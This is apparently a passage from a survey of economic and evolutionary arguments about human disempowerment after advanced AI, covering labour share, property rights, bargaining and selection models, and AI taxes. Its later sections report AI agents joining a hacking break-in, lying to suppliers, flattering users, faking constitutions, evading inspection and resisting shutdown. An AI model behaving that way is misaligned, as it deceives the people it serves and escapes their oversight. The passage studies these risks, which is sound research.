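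Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people remain well off, perhaps better off than before, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

The labour share could fall further than in the table. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, the labour share approaches zero, and wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) warns that average wages could fall below what a person needs to live, while acknowledging that they have risen through two centuries of automation.

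Economists often reply with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything can find work, because the better worker's time is more valuable elsewhere. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* points out that this works only because the surgeon can't copy herself. If a firm can start another copy of an AI, it will pay a person no more than the copy costs. Comparative advantage would still hold, but the wage might be one ten-thousandth of the legal minimum. At that wage, fitting slow human workers into a fast automated process could cost more than their work is worth.

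### Rich owners and machine buyers

Discussions of this future often conflate two outcomes that need different remedies. In one, a few people own most of the capital and do most of the spending. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an extreme version in which the rich no longer depend on anyone else's labour and withdraw into "palace households". He considers this version a tail risk and calls the problem "Humans vs Humans". Such a market still serves human wants, but only those of the few people with money, and redistribution could in principle correct it.

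The other outcome is that AI systems direct the spending, either because they own capital or because human owners have left the decisions to them. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* stresses that the worry about AI replacing labour goes beyond inequality, because society as a whole would have less reason to care about people. A human owner who builds a data centre to run an elaborate private game at least gets something out of it. GDP could record the same amount if an AI built the data centre to run more copies of itself, although perhaps no person would benefit.

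The two can overlap. Pension savers might own a company whose AI managers reinvest all its profits. The savers would grow richer on paper, but the AI would decide what the company buys. Giving the savers more shares would do little about this unless they could also change the managers' decisions.

### What owners would want

Defenders of markets reply that machines cannot form an economy of their own as long as people own things. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined one company that buys steel to make mining robots and another that buys mining robots to make steel. The two expand across the universe, though nobody wants either product. According to FEE's *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), this scenario ignores where prices come from. Land that suits vines is expensive to rent because people will pay for wine. Similarly, the robot company can get ore only if the mine's owner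 gets something in return. On this view, machines would have to earn any resources they came to control by serving the original human owners.

A related worry is that output would shrink because workers without wages could not buy it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas illustrates this with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers have no money, so the island sells 200 items a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

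Imas also gives a numerical version. Households buy a basic amount whatever their income. Workers also spend 90 per cent of each extra dollar, and owners spend 20 per cent. Output is the basic amount divided by the fraction of extra income that people don't spend. With a labour share of 60 per cent, people spend 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62 per cent of extra income, so a basic amount of 38 gives an output of 38/0.38 = 100. If the labour share falls to 5 per cent, they spend 23.5 per cent. Lower prices raise the basic amount to 40, but output drops to 40/0.765, or about 52.

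The example assumes that the owners don't invest their savings. If they invest them in data centres, laboratories and factories, that spending replaces the workers' spending. Imas thinks a shrinking economy is unlikely for this reason, and also because people keep finding new things to want and governments would probably act first.

Rich people might also keep others in work by paying for human company and attention. In an experiment that Imas described to Patel, people offered more for an art print if a person had made it than if AI had. They offered much less for the human print when there were 500 copies, which suggests that they partly valued a connection with the artist. Patients could likewise value a connection with a doctor who explains a diagnosis after AI has done all the other work.

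Trammell doubted that this would keep the labour share high. An economist in medieval Mongolia might have predicted that once horses, yurts and yogurt became cheap, people would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

Owners also differ in how much they want to spend. Suppose two people start with equal wealth and each earn 5 per cent a year on it. One spends the whole return, some of it on musicians and cooks, and the other reinvests everything in machines. After 50 years, the second owns 92 per cent of their combined wealth. The economy would then mostly build what the saver wants, and the same would be true if the saver were an AI.

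### Whether property would protect people

People could live off what they own only if property rights survived. Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, outlines a world in which AIs spend decades working alongside people under the existing property system. By the time AIs do nearly all the work, people live off their land and companies. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs would preserve this system if switching to another shared rule would do them more harm than good. An AI that helped take people's property would have to consider that its own could be taken next.

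Assadi acknowledges that some alternative rules would exclude people, such as a rule that only AIs can own property, or only those with a superhuman ability to coordinate. And if one AI far surpassed everyone else, it would have no other powerful agents to alarm.

*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* adds that a property right is often just a row in a database, which matters only because a state is willing and able to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that states would stay willing. Governments funded by oil revenue tend to be less responsive to citizens than those funded by taxing them, and a government funded by AI profits might be less responsive too. If it also paid most people's incomes, they would depend on it much more than it depended on them, so redistribution might solve the economic problem but create a political one.

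Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that people could lose their position even if everyone respected their property rights. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, in many countries without violence. The best returns came from new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, and most of the growth went to newcomers. Landlords could set a field's rent by what it would yield, but they knew much less than a manufacturer about what a factory there would earn.

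Investors in an AI economy could face the same difficulty. They could try to own a small piece of everything, but even today no fund holds every start-up. If newcomers take 1 per cent of the original owners' share in each round of growth, that share halves in 69 rounds, or in seven if they take 10 per cent. Beren also notes that shareholders have little control over managers who know far more about the company, and expects shareholders to have even less over AI managers.

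The original owners could still become much richer. If the economy grows by 10 per cent in each round, it is about 700 times larger after 69 rounds, and half of that larger economy is worth about 360 times what they started with. Beren accepts that people might live in great abundance while their share shrinks towards zero. The argument also requires AIs that can accumulate wealth of their own, and Beren sees little direct economic incentive to build these instead of AIs that follow human instructions.

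### Cheap goods and scarce land

Lower prices could make up for a smaller share of income, as they have for many past losses. But AI can cut some prices much more than others. Suppose a household spends £1,000 a month, half on things that AI can make cheaply and half on housing, food and energy. AI cuts the cost of the first half by 90 per cent, to £50. Data centres and automated factories compete for land and power, which doubles the cost of the second half to £1,000. The household now needs £1,050 a month to buy the same things.

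The household's old purchases now cost £1,050, slightly more than it can afford. It may still be better off, because it could take a smaller flat and buy far more of everything else. If housing, food and energy instead became five times as expensive, they would cost £2,500, and cheap entertainment would do little to make up for that. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could drive up prices like this by outbidding people for land, energy and raw materials, and that suppliers of human necessities could close as people's share of spending fell.

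### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the people who would resist. But English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI when they went on strike in 2023. Many of the workers AI displaces will be highly skilled and may be better at organising.

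Jedlička also doubts that AI would spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese state has tighter control over what companies deploy. These differences make it less likely that people would lose power everywhere at once, though countries that hold back on AI may face pressure from rivals that don't.

The objection exposes a real gap in the forecast, but the economic argument partly explains why resistance could weaken. A strike puts little pressure on an employer who has already replaced the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to help governments stop unrest before it spreads. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect, and predicts conflict more than successful resistance. A violent struggle over AI could itself leave people worse off.

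People therefore have the most power to change course while firms still need them, but they might not use it if the decline is slow. Imas told Patel that a rise in unemployment of about two percentage points can transform politics, and that governments spent quickly when COVID-19 struck. But American telephone operators lost their jobs to automation gradually, between 1920 and 1940, and moved to lower-paid work in other sectors without anything that looked like an emergency.

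### What AI would pay for people's cooperation

Some economists and technology leaders hope that people and AI will keep needing each other. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners mutualism. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models this relationship as a bargain over one unit of resources, of which people get a share x and AI keeps 1 − x. AI produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability, if people get enough to sustain their work and institutions, and only a fraction θ of that if they don't. When θ is 0, AI produces nothing without people, and when θ is 1, it doesn't need them.

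An AI that cares nothing for people will share resources only if it produces more that way than by keeping everything and working alone:

κ(1 − x) > κθ, so x < 1 − θ

AI's capability cancels out, so the share of resources it would give up to people depends only on how much it needs their help. Suppose AI working alone could produce 60 per cent as much as it does with people's help (θ = 0.6). It would then give up at most 40 per cent of the resources. Suppose also that AI has made resources five times as productive when people use them, so people need only 20 per cent to be as well off as before AI. Both sides can then gain from a deal. If θ rises to 0.9, AI will give up at most 10 per cent, and no deal it would accept leaves people as well off as they were.

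Even when θ is 0.6, an AI with a strong bargaining position might offer people far less than 40 per cent. If several AIs bid for people's cooperation, they raise their offers until the winner gains nothing from winning, and people receive the full 40 per cent. But when θ is 0.9 the bidding stops at 10 per cent, and when θ is 1 nobody bids. The traveller with two competing hotel advisers benefited from their rivalry because both wanted her booking, and neither would have a reason to advise her if she had no money.

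People might also gain leverage if AI stood to lose from a breakdown in bargaining, for instance through laws with real penalties. If they could destroy a quarter of what AI produces, even a fully independent AI would agree to give them up to that share. Mohseni warns that the penalty would have to grow with AI's output and that someone would have to enforce it.

A common reply is that growth will shrink the share of resources people need. If people could use resources 50 times as productively, they would need only 2 per cent of them, and a deal could survive until θ reached 0.98. But a fully independent AI that wanted ever more resources would lose something by leaving people even that much. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if AI could get all it wanted without taking what they have. The model also assumes that AI becomes less dependent on people as it improves, which may never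 fully happen if new tasks for people keep appearing.

AI's dependence on people protects only those it cannot easily replace with other people. If several identical groups can supply what AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A small group that controlled the supply of chips could therefore prosper long after everyone else had lost their leverage, and average human welfare could rise while most people became worse off. If AI remains a tool, everyone else must bargain with this group rather than with AI, and they depend on how much its members care about them.

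Once AI no longer needs people, they depend on how much it cares about their welfare, and it may have learned to care about a proxy instead. Suppose an AI gives human welfare a weight of 0.9 and its own goal a weight of 0.1, but half of the welfare measure it uses stays constant however people are doing. In Mohseni's model, the AI bargains as if it gave welfare a weight of 0.82. If only a tenth of the measure responds to how people are doing, the effective weight is 0.47.

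## Whether market selection favours AI that serves people

Mohseni's model and Pinter's account of how prices restrain agents both take an AI's goals as given. But AI now helps make more AI, and the goals of the systems that spread fastest will become common. A market could therefore fill up with AI that neglects people, even if nobody wanted this and most developers had designed their systems well.

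Economists study what spreads using a test from biology called evolutionary stability. An outcome is stable if a few slightly different individuals cannot multiply faster than the ordinary ones. Suppose every school uses the same AI tutor, and a programming error creates a version that spends a little of each lesson advertising itself. The original outcome is stable if schools notice the adverts and drop the new version, but unstable if the new version spreads to new schools faster than the original, however good the original was for pupils.

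### Machines that make machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) applies this test to a competitive economy with a fixed supply of electricity. Each firm owns one machine and decides how much electricity to give it, but the machine's software determines what it makes. A machine of type h first makes up to h copies of itself, software included, and then turns the rest of its output into consumer goods. Machines wear out as they work, so each must make exactly one copy to keep their number steady, and type 1 therefore serves people best.

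Suppose a machine can produce £3 of output from £2 of electricity. A type 1 machine makes one copy of itself, worth £1, and £2 of consumer goods. A type 1.1 machine makes 1.1 copies of itself and only £1.90 of consumer goods. If both types get the same electricity, the type 1.1 machines multiply by 1.1 each generation while the type 1 machines only replace themselves. Starting from one in a million, the type 1.1 machines would be as numerous as the type 1 machines after about 145 generations.

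Prices can prevent this if buyers know each machine's type. Suppose buyers pay £1 for a type 1 machine and nothing for one that over-copies. A firm with a type 1.1 machine then earns £1.90, which doesn't cover its electricity. No other amount of electricity would make the machine profitable either, so the firm leaves it switched off and it makes no copies. With these prices, the efficient outcome is stable. But if buyers paid £1 for every machine, a firm would earn £3 with either type, and over-copiers would spread even though everyone could identify them.

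If buyers cannot tell the types of machine apart, an over-copier gets as much electricity as any other machine, and it spreads. As the machines multiply, each gets less electricity and produces less, until it makes only enough to replace itself and people get nothing. This outcome is stable because no machine has enough electricity to make more than one copy. It happens even though people own every firm and all the electricity, so it is a different problem from a loss of purchasing power.

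### Why small deviations escape detection

Ely and Szentes consider a third case the most realistic, in which buyers see how many copies a machine made, but with a random error. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 in either direction. An ordinary machine can then give any reading from 0.9 to 1.1, so only a reading above 1.1 proves that a machine over-copies. Suppose buyers scrap every copy made by a machine with such a reading. A line of type h machines then grows each generation by an average factor of:

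h × G(1.1 − h)

Here G(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. The table is based on the assumption that errors near zero are the most common and that the probability density falls linearly to zero at an error of 0.1.

| Copies each machine makes | Chance of detection | Growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.10 | 50% | 0.55 |

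Buyers can stop a machine that makes 5 per cent too many copies, but not one that makes 1 per cent too many. Halving the deviation halves the advantage but quarters the risk of detection, so a small enough deviation always gives a net advantage.

The same holds for more accurate readings. With errors of up to a, the growth factor is h × G(1 + a − h), and its slope at h = 1 is G(a) − g(a), where g is the density of the errors. G(a) is 1 because no error exceeds a, and g(a) is 0 because errors become vanishingly rare near a. The slope is therefore 1, so making slightly more than one copy raises the growth factor above 1. Ely and Szentes conclude that with any noise at all, the only stable outcome is that people consume nothing.

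The theorem does not cover how quickly this happens. In the example, a type 1.01 line would take about 2,800 generations to grow from one in a million machines to half of them. If readings were ten times as accurate, even the fastest-growing line would take about 276,000 generations. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) puts a cycle of AI training and deployment at three months to a year. At that pace, 2,800 generations would take at least 700 years. If AI could produce a new generation every minute, they would take about two days.

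### How people could stop the spread

Ely and Szentes assume that a machine installs its own software on every machine it makes, whereas today human developers mostly decide which software to install. If firms reinstalled the original software on a random 1 per cent of machines each generation, the type 1.01 line would shrink by about 0.5 per cent a generation instead of growing by 0.5 per cent. Firms would need a clean copy of the original software and machines that could not block the change, but they would not need to know which machines over-copied.

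Buyers in the model also treat any reading that an ordinary machine could produce as normal. If they instead scrapped all copies from machines with readings above 1.08, they would lose 2 per cent of the copies made by ordinary machines and 4.5 per cent of those made by type 1.01 machines. The type 1.01 line would then shrink by 1.6 per cent a generation relative to the ordinary machines, since 1.01 × 0.955 / 0.98 = 0.984, and smaller deviations would give no advantage either. But no single buyer has a reason to be this strict, because nearly every machine with a high reading is a good one while over-copiers are rare. A regulator would therefore have to impose the rule on the whole market.

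The result also depends on the pattern of errors. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would detect a type 1.01 machine 5 per cent of the time, and its line would shrink. The result depends, too, on software changing in tiny steps. Developers often replace a whole model or training method, and few changes that large would fall within the narrow range that escapes detection. However, an AI that understood the test could choose a deviation within that range.

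In the model's outcome where people get nothing, machines and electricity both have a price of zero, so a firm neither gains nor loses by running a machine that makes nothing for anyone. The model has no government. A real government would see consumption falling long before it reached zero, and could cut off electricity to firms that produced little for people.

### When helping people pays

Noise does less damage if people can reward AI for particular acts of help. Lo and Zhao model competing lineages of AI, such as families of models that share the same training. Helping people costs a lineage a fraction c of the resources it could otherwise spend on growth. People reward a helpful act with probability s and an unhelpful one, by mistake, with probability 1 − s. The reward is B, measured as a fraction of the same resources. If s is above a half, selection favours AI that always helps when:

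(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

Suppose helping uses 10 per cent of resources and the reward is 15 per cent. If people judge correctly 80 per cent of the time, the expected gain from helping is (0.8 − 0.2) × 15 = 9 per cent, which doesn't cover the 10 per cent used. At 85 per cent accuracy, the gain rises to 10.5 per cent, which is enough.

People can judge far less accurately in Lo and Zhao's model than in Ely and Szentes's economy and still get a good outcome. Each act in Lo and Zhao's model either helps or doesn't, so a lineage that helps less often loses rewards in proportion, whereas an over-copier in Ely and Szentes's economy can make its deviation so small that buyers almost never notice. The condition is therefore easier to meet when customers can judge each service separately, such as the repair of a broken spreadsheet, than when a slight bias is spread over thousands of answers.

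The reward must also go to the lineage that helped. If helpful AI makes people richer and they spend the money on AI in general, rivals that did nothing for people gain just as much.

A lineage may also gain from helping people if it relies on them to restore it after failures that hit all its copies at once. Suppose these failures occur in 5 per cent of generations, helping puts a lineage at a 10 per cent disadvantage, and people target their repairs with 90 per cent accuracy. If a lineage cannot repair itself at all, selection favours one that helps 38 per cent of the time. The favoured rate falls to 14 per cent if the lineage can repair itself a fifth as well as people can, and to zero if it can do so about a third as well. Lo and Zhao warn that people may also stop making the effort to judge AI, because they can share the benefits while leaving the work to others. Harsher penalties are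 not a reliable fix, because they can favour AI that evades inspection or only appears to comply.

### AI agents that police one another

AI agents might be able to enforce good behaviour on each other. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies this in an economy of AI farmers that people no longer control. Half the farmers grow barley and half grow hops, and each needs a partner with the other crop to make beer. Before agreeing to trade, a farmer reads its partner's constitution, a short list of principles. Each farmer then decides how much of its beer to send to people and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms close each round, and farmers who invest more take over more of the vacant ones.

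Sharing is therefore a disadvantage unless other farmers reward it. An altruist, who sends half its beer to people and trades with anyone, grows half as fast as a selfish farmer who keeps everything. First-order enforcers also share, but refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't. This keeps selfish farmers out at first. But while everyone shares, altruists do just as well as enforcers, so they can become common. Selfish farmers can then trade with them.

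Recursive enforcers refuse to trade with anyone who lacks their full set of rules, including the rule to refuse such trades. A rare newcomer without all of these rules finds almost nobody to trade with and dies out, so in theory a population of recursive enforcers is stable.

Recursive enforcers are much more vulnerable when newcomers are not rare. Suppose a fraction u of farmers are selfish and the rest are enforcers who share half their beer. Each group can trade only within itself, so selfish farmers grow in proportion to u, while enforcers, who invest only half, grow in proportion to (1 − u)/2. Selfish farmers therefore grow faster once u exceeds a third. If mutations keep occurring, chance will eventually carry u past a third. The reverse shift is much harder because enforcers need more than two thirds of the population to grow faster. With ten farms and very rare mutations, enforcers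 make up only about 0.2 per cent of the population in the long run.

Chassang's solution is a pragmatic enforcer that shares and refuses trades only when its own kind has a large enough majority, and otherwise behaves like a selfish farmer. If sharing means giving up half its beer, it must wait until its kind makes up at least two-thirds of farmers. It then never grows more slowly than its selfish rivals. Chassang proves that in a population of only these two types, with very rare mutations, all farmers are pragmatic enforcers at least half the time. But people get nothing whenever pragmatic enforcers are in the minority.

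Chassang also ran a simulation in which a language model, GPT-6 Luna, made decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. All farms started with the same constitution, which required them to return at least half their beer to people, and they could revise it after each round. The pragmatic version allowed a farm to return 30 per cent when its partner made no commitment to share. The table gives averages over ten runs.

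| Starting constitution | Beer sent to people | Share of all beer | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| First-order enforcer | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Recursive enforcer | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

Recursive enforcers sent people a larger share of the beer than first-order enforcers did, but barely more beer, because they turned down so many trades. Pragmatic enforcers sent 27 per cent more beer than first-order enforcers, though the statistical evidence is borderline. All four populations shared less over time. Among altruists, first-order enforcers and recursive enforcers, people's share had fallen to about 6 per cent in the last 20 rounds.

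Selection may not be the main cause of this decline. Each round, the simulation had a one-in-four chance of rewriting one of a farm's ten possible principles from scratch, so the farm's sharing rule had a 2.5 per cent chance of being rewritten. Over 100 rounds, this alone would overwrite about 92 per cent of sharing rules, even if sharing did not slow a farm's growth. The enforcers' rules also left a loophole, because enforcers shared half their beer but accepted partners who promised only 40 per cent. A farm that shares 40 per cent invests 60 per cent instead of 50, so it grows 20 per cent faster and enforcers still accept it.

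Enforcement depends on farmers being able to read each other's real principles. A selfish farmer that could display a false constitution would trade with everyone and share nothing. Chassang points out that Anthropic publishes details of Claude's constitution, but that outsiders would find it hard to check that Claude applies it in every important decision. Agents could judge each other by past behaviour instead, but that would bring back the noise that lets small deviations spread. Enforcement also requires agents to need each other, so a company that grew both barley and hops could ignore every enforcer.

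### Natural selection or domestication

Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI meets all three conditions and that competition will favour selfish systems. Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends harm. The definition is broad enough to include AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better. An agent that is hard to switch off stays in use longer, and one that only appears useful can still attract buyers.

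Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dogs meet the same three conditions, and that most breeds are gentle because breeders decided which dogs could reproduce. They call AI domesticated as long as people decide which systems to copy, release and withdraw. On this view, competition between companies need not produce selfish AI, because customers and regulators do much of the selecting. For example, airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry (2025) adds in *The Selfish Machine* that some chatbots have become so cautious that customers complain they are boring.

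Hendrycks anticipated this objection. If companies choose whichever AI keeps them competitive, it matters little that people do the choosing. Aviation is also a favourable example, because a plane crash is public and investigators can usually find the cause. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to understand than an aircraft and can fail in more ways. They point out that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genetics, although their crops sometimes turned poisonous.

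Domestication also serves the breeder, who may not be the customer. Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI need not be safe, since an army could select for AI that kills efficiently. Similarly, a company that wants people to use its product for longer could select for an obedient tutor that teaches very little. Their argument therefore answers the fear that AI will seize power better than it answers the fear that AI will neglect its users' wellbeing.

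Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show how closely selection can follow what a market pays for. They had 20 AI agents answer arithmetic questions for 100 units of currency per question. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with an altered copy of a profitable one. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right more than 80 per cent of the time to make money. Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. In the other market, agents paid for every token they wrote but nothing for mistakes, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent.

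Nobody told the agents the payment rules, so the agents could not have been gaming them. The second market selected for short answers, and agents that showed less working got more sums wrong. When the researchers instead removed agents at random, accuracy rose to 67 per cent. This rise could be due to chance, but if rewriting the instructions tends to improve accuracy, selection explains only part of the first market's rise to 94 per cent. In the second market, selection would have had to overcome that tendency to bring accuracy down to 10 per cent. People set the rules in both markets, as breeders do. The second market produced useless agents because its rules left out what a customer would care about, though a real customer who checked the answers would soon have stopped paying.

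### Evidence that would favour each side

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI could become dangerously selfish if it escaped human control and reproduced on its own, which they call "going feral". AI systems that obtained computing power and copied themselves without permission would therefore be strong evidence for Hendrycks's view. The 2026 Hugging Face hacking incident partly fits this description. According to Lo and Zhao, about 700 agents from an OpenAI evaluation took part in the break-in. Chassang describes how they shared techniques on a message board and recruited each other, although some refused on ethical grounds. Ideas spread between agents, but the official reports do not suggest that any agent made a full copy of itself.

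Both sides would expect companies in ordinary markets to remove misconduct that customers can see. A better test is whether new models also behave better when they have no reason to think anyone is checking. If they do, selection by people is working as Boudry and Friederich hope. If only visible misconduct declines, selection is favouring AI that looks good, as Hendrycks predicts. The vending machine games give mixed evidence, since Claude Opus 5.5 refused to join the price cartels that Opus 5 had joined but still lied to suppliers.

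It would also help to know whether companies with safer AI gain or lose customers, and how easily people can replace a system that misbehaves. OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. If a hospital needed a year to replace a faulty agent, it would keep using the agent until then however badly it served patients, and people would have much less influence over which systems stay in use.

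## Taxes, liability and rules on product design

Markets favor whatever is profitable, so one way to get AI that serves people is to make harming them expensive. Governments can tax a harmful activity, make firms pay for damage afterwards, or ban particular designs. Each approach needs some measure of harm, and a firm's AI can then optimize for that measure too.

### Charging for harm in advance

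A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax (after the economist Arthur Pigou), raises the price of an activity by the cost that people ignore. That cost may fall on outsiders (an externality) or on the users themselves (an internality).

Suppose the value of another hour on a free video app starts at £2 and falls steadily by 10p for each hour watched that week. Users stop after 20 hours, when another hour is worth nothing to them. If each hour also costs them 50p in lost sleep, which they ignore, they would be better off stopping after 15 hours. The extra five hours leave them £1.25 a week worse off (½ × 5 × 50p). A tax of 50p an hour would make them stop at 15 hours, and the government can return the money in equal payments.

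The tax suits only people whose ignored cost is 50p. The table shows what three kinds of user lose each week by watching too much or too little.

| Cost the user ignores, per hour | Best number of hours | Weekly loss without the tax | Weekly loss with a 50p tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | £0 | £1.25 |
| 50p | 15 | £1.25 | £0 |
| £1 | 10 | £5.00 | £1.25 |

With equal numbers of each, the tax cuts the average loss from £2.08 to 83p, but people who had no problem end up worse off.

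According to *Shrouded Sin Taxes* (2024), the usual rule is to set the tax equal to the average mistake of consumers who are deciding whether to buy a little more or less. This works only if they notice the tax. If consumers notice half of it, the government must charge £1 to have the effect of 50p, and if some notice all of it and others none, no single rate suits everyone. The paper concludes that German betting firms considerably weakened a tax on sports betting by obscuring it, and that requiring them to post odds that include the tax would help.

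A tax on a free app can also change how the firm behaves. If advertisers pay 60p for each hour of viewing, a tax of 50p an hour leaves the firm with 10p, so it has much less reason to keep people watching. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) proposes a corrective tax on capturing attention, and Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists a tax on surveillance advertising among the options for American governments. Firms already record viewing time, so a tax office could measure it. But an AI that maximised profit after tax might fit more adverts into each minute, which would lower the tax bill without helping viewers. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) points to extensive research on corrective taxes against pollution, but wasted attention is harder to measure than smoke.

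Charges are simplest where someone already measures the harm. In Ohio, other electricity customers can end up paying for power lines that new data centres reserve but never use. The state therefore makes large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*).

Faivre and Cen note that governments usually tax a proxy for less tangible harms and often don't know the right rate. Suppose a government wants AI developers to pay the people whose work trained their models. A developer could earn a reward based on the total amount paid by signing one large contract with one publisher, or a reward based on the number of people paid by sending a penny each to a million writers. Faivre and Cen doubt that taxes suit some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

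### A tax on replacing workers

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) calculate a corrective tax for the harm that firms do to one another when they replace workers with AI. The replaced workers spend less, and their former employer's rivals bear most of the lost sales.

Suppose a task costs £100 with a worker and £30 with AI. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their income elsewhere. Each automated task then removes 0.5 × 0.7 × £100 = £35 from the industry's sales. With ten equal firms, the firm that automates the task loses £3.50 in sales and its rivals lose £31.50, so the corrective tax is £31.50 a task.

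Suppose also that fitting AI into the work costs nothing for the easiest task and rises steadily to £100 for the hardest. Without the tax, each firm automates 66.5 per cent of tasks, because the cost reaches £66.50 at that point and 70 − 3.50 − 66.50 = 0. The firms' combined profit is highest when they automate 35 per cent, and the tax brings them to that level. A tax on profits would not change how much each firm automates, because it takes the same share of profit at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same. A basic income would not change it either, although it would help the people who lost their jobs.

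The model supports the tax less strongly than these figures suggest. In its basic version, output is fixed, so the lost sales take the form of lower prices. The model counts the firms' lower revenue as a loss but leaves out the buyers' gain. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, the right policy would be a subsidy. The tax office would also have to know which tasks AI had taken over from people. A new firm that had never employed anyone would have no record of replacing workers, so it could avoid the tax and undercut older firms that paid it.

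### Taxing AI by the token

Most proposals to tax AI aim to replace lost tax revenue. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour. That revenue would shrink if AI took over much of the work. The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) favours a surcharge on the tokens that customers buy. At a rate of 10 per cent, the seller would owe the customer's country 10 cents for each $1 it bills, so countries without AI companies of their own would also benefit.

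A bill in the US House of Representatives takes a similar approach. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* identifies it as the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that major AI companies would pay 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 per cent, and the money would create jobs in areas such as construction and child care. But the official unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so the tax could stay low if displaced workers stopped looking.

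A token tax could restore some of the spending power that people lose with their wages. But it would not steer AI towards better uses, because a maths lesson and a flattering chat of the same length would incur the same tax. Gordon and Patel add in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that an AI tax cannot both raise a lot of money and sharply reduce use. A 10 per cent tax on sales of £100 million raises £9.8 million if use falls by 2 per cent, but only £4 million if use falls by 60 per cent.

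Companies could also under-report their tokens. The same text can break into tokens in several valid ways, so a company could report the smallest number. It could also hide the tokens that a model uses to reason before it answers. Irwin and colleagues want the firms that rent out computing power to check the count from outside. If that fails, the company would pay a standard amount for its type of model, and as a last resort auditors would look inside the system. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to do the first two, so for now the tax would need the audits, which are the most intrusive method. A standard amount would also remove the tax incentive to use fewer tokens, because a company would owe the same tax on a long answer as on a short one.

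Customers can escape the tax by running an open model on their own machines, and Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on buying AI from outside could push firms to develop it in-house. A fixed fee also becomes a heavier tax as prices fall. A fee of 10p on tokens that sell for £1 is a 10 per cent tax, but if the price falls 13-fold in a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate it has for a given level of performance, the same fee becomes a 130 per cent tax. A percentage tax avoids this, but its revenue falls unless use grows as fast as the price drops.

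Economists disagree most about whether businesses should pay a token tax. Korinek and Lockwood accept one on consumers but would exempt businesses, because taxes on business purchases build up along a supply chain. If a product passes through three firms and the tax adds 10 per cent each time, the final price rises by 33 per cent. They also oppose taxes on computing power and robots for now, though they would consider taxing AI systems that ran companies on their own and reinvested nearly everything. Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

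Irwin and colleagues also exempt business use from the token tax. The exemption protects investment, but it lets a firm replace its call centre with AI without paying the tax. A government that wants to slow the replacement of workers therefore needs a different tax from a government that only wants revenue.

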